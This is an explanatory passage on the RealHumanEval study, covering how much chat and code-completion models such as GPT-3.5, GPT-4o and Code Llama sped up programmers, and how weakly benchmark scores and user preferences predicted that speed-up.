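In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with 243 people, 80% of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to complete as many Python tasks as possible. A control group worked without a model. Other groups could chat with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or one of two sizes of Code Llama. The remaining groups each had one of three models that completed code as they typed. The models didn't see the task unless the participant described it. The study didn't include GPT-4 itself.

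People in the control group spent an average of 400 seconds on a task. The table combines the chat and code completion groups for each model family.

| Model | Difference in time per task | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, 7 billion parameters | 10 seconds longer | Not given |
| Code Llama, 34 billion parameters | 64 seconds shorter | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 60 seconds shorter | 0.10 |

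Only GPT-3.5's effect was statistically significant, and none of the models significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the session was too short for the time saved to add up to extra tasks.

Benchmark scores did predict which model would be least useful, but the gap between two models' HumanEval scores was a poor predictor of how much more the better one would help. The larger Code Llama chat model scored 19% higher than the smaller one, and people using it were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama, but people using it were only 8% faster. People were not significantly faster with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5.

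The 8% difference doesn't show that better models had stopped helping, because its 95% interval runs from 11% slower to 25% faster. Most groups had only 25 to 35 people, and times varied a lot. If the paper's standard deviation of 153 seconds refers to differences between participants, a comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of nearly 80 seconds, about the size of GPT-3.5's effect. The GPT-4o group also took part later than the others, so its participants weren't randomly assigned alongside them.

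The choice of tasks also limited how much a better model could help. The researchers made sure that none of the models could solve every task, and that an experienced programmer could finish each one in under 20 minutes. The differences between models could be much larger on a job lasting days.

The type of task seems to have mattered at least as much as the model. With a model's help, people were 26% faster at rearranging data and 17% faster at editing existing code, but 11% slower on algorithm problems, which came from HumanEval. These differences are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that explaining a small puzzle to a model and checking its answer can take longer than solving it unaided.

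Programmers' preferences were a poor guide to which models made them faster. They accepted 9% of the smaller Code Llama's code completions and 5% of the larger one's, although they worked faster with the larger one. In chat, they copied code from 29% of the smaller model's replies and 27% of the larger one's, a difference that wasn't significant. Participants complained that the larger model's completions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language. Its chat version was also slow, taking about ten seconds to reply when the others took five. With so few models, a single unpopular one can erase the correlation between preference and speed, so the study can't show how weak that correlation is in general.

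Acceptance also measures only the first reaction, since people often accept a suggestion to see it in place and then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked which accepted suggestions were still in the program up to a minute later. More of the larger Code Llama's remained than the smaller one's, which agrees better with the task times. Participants' ratings didn't match their performance either, as they found chat significantly more helpful than code completion but performed about equally well with both when the models came from the same family.
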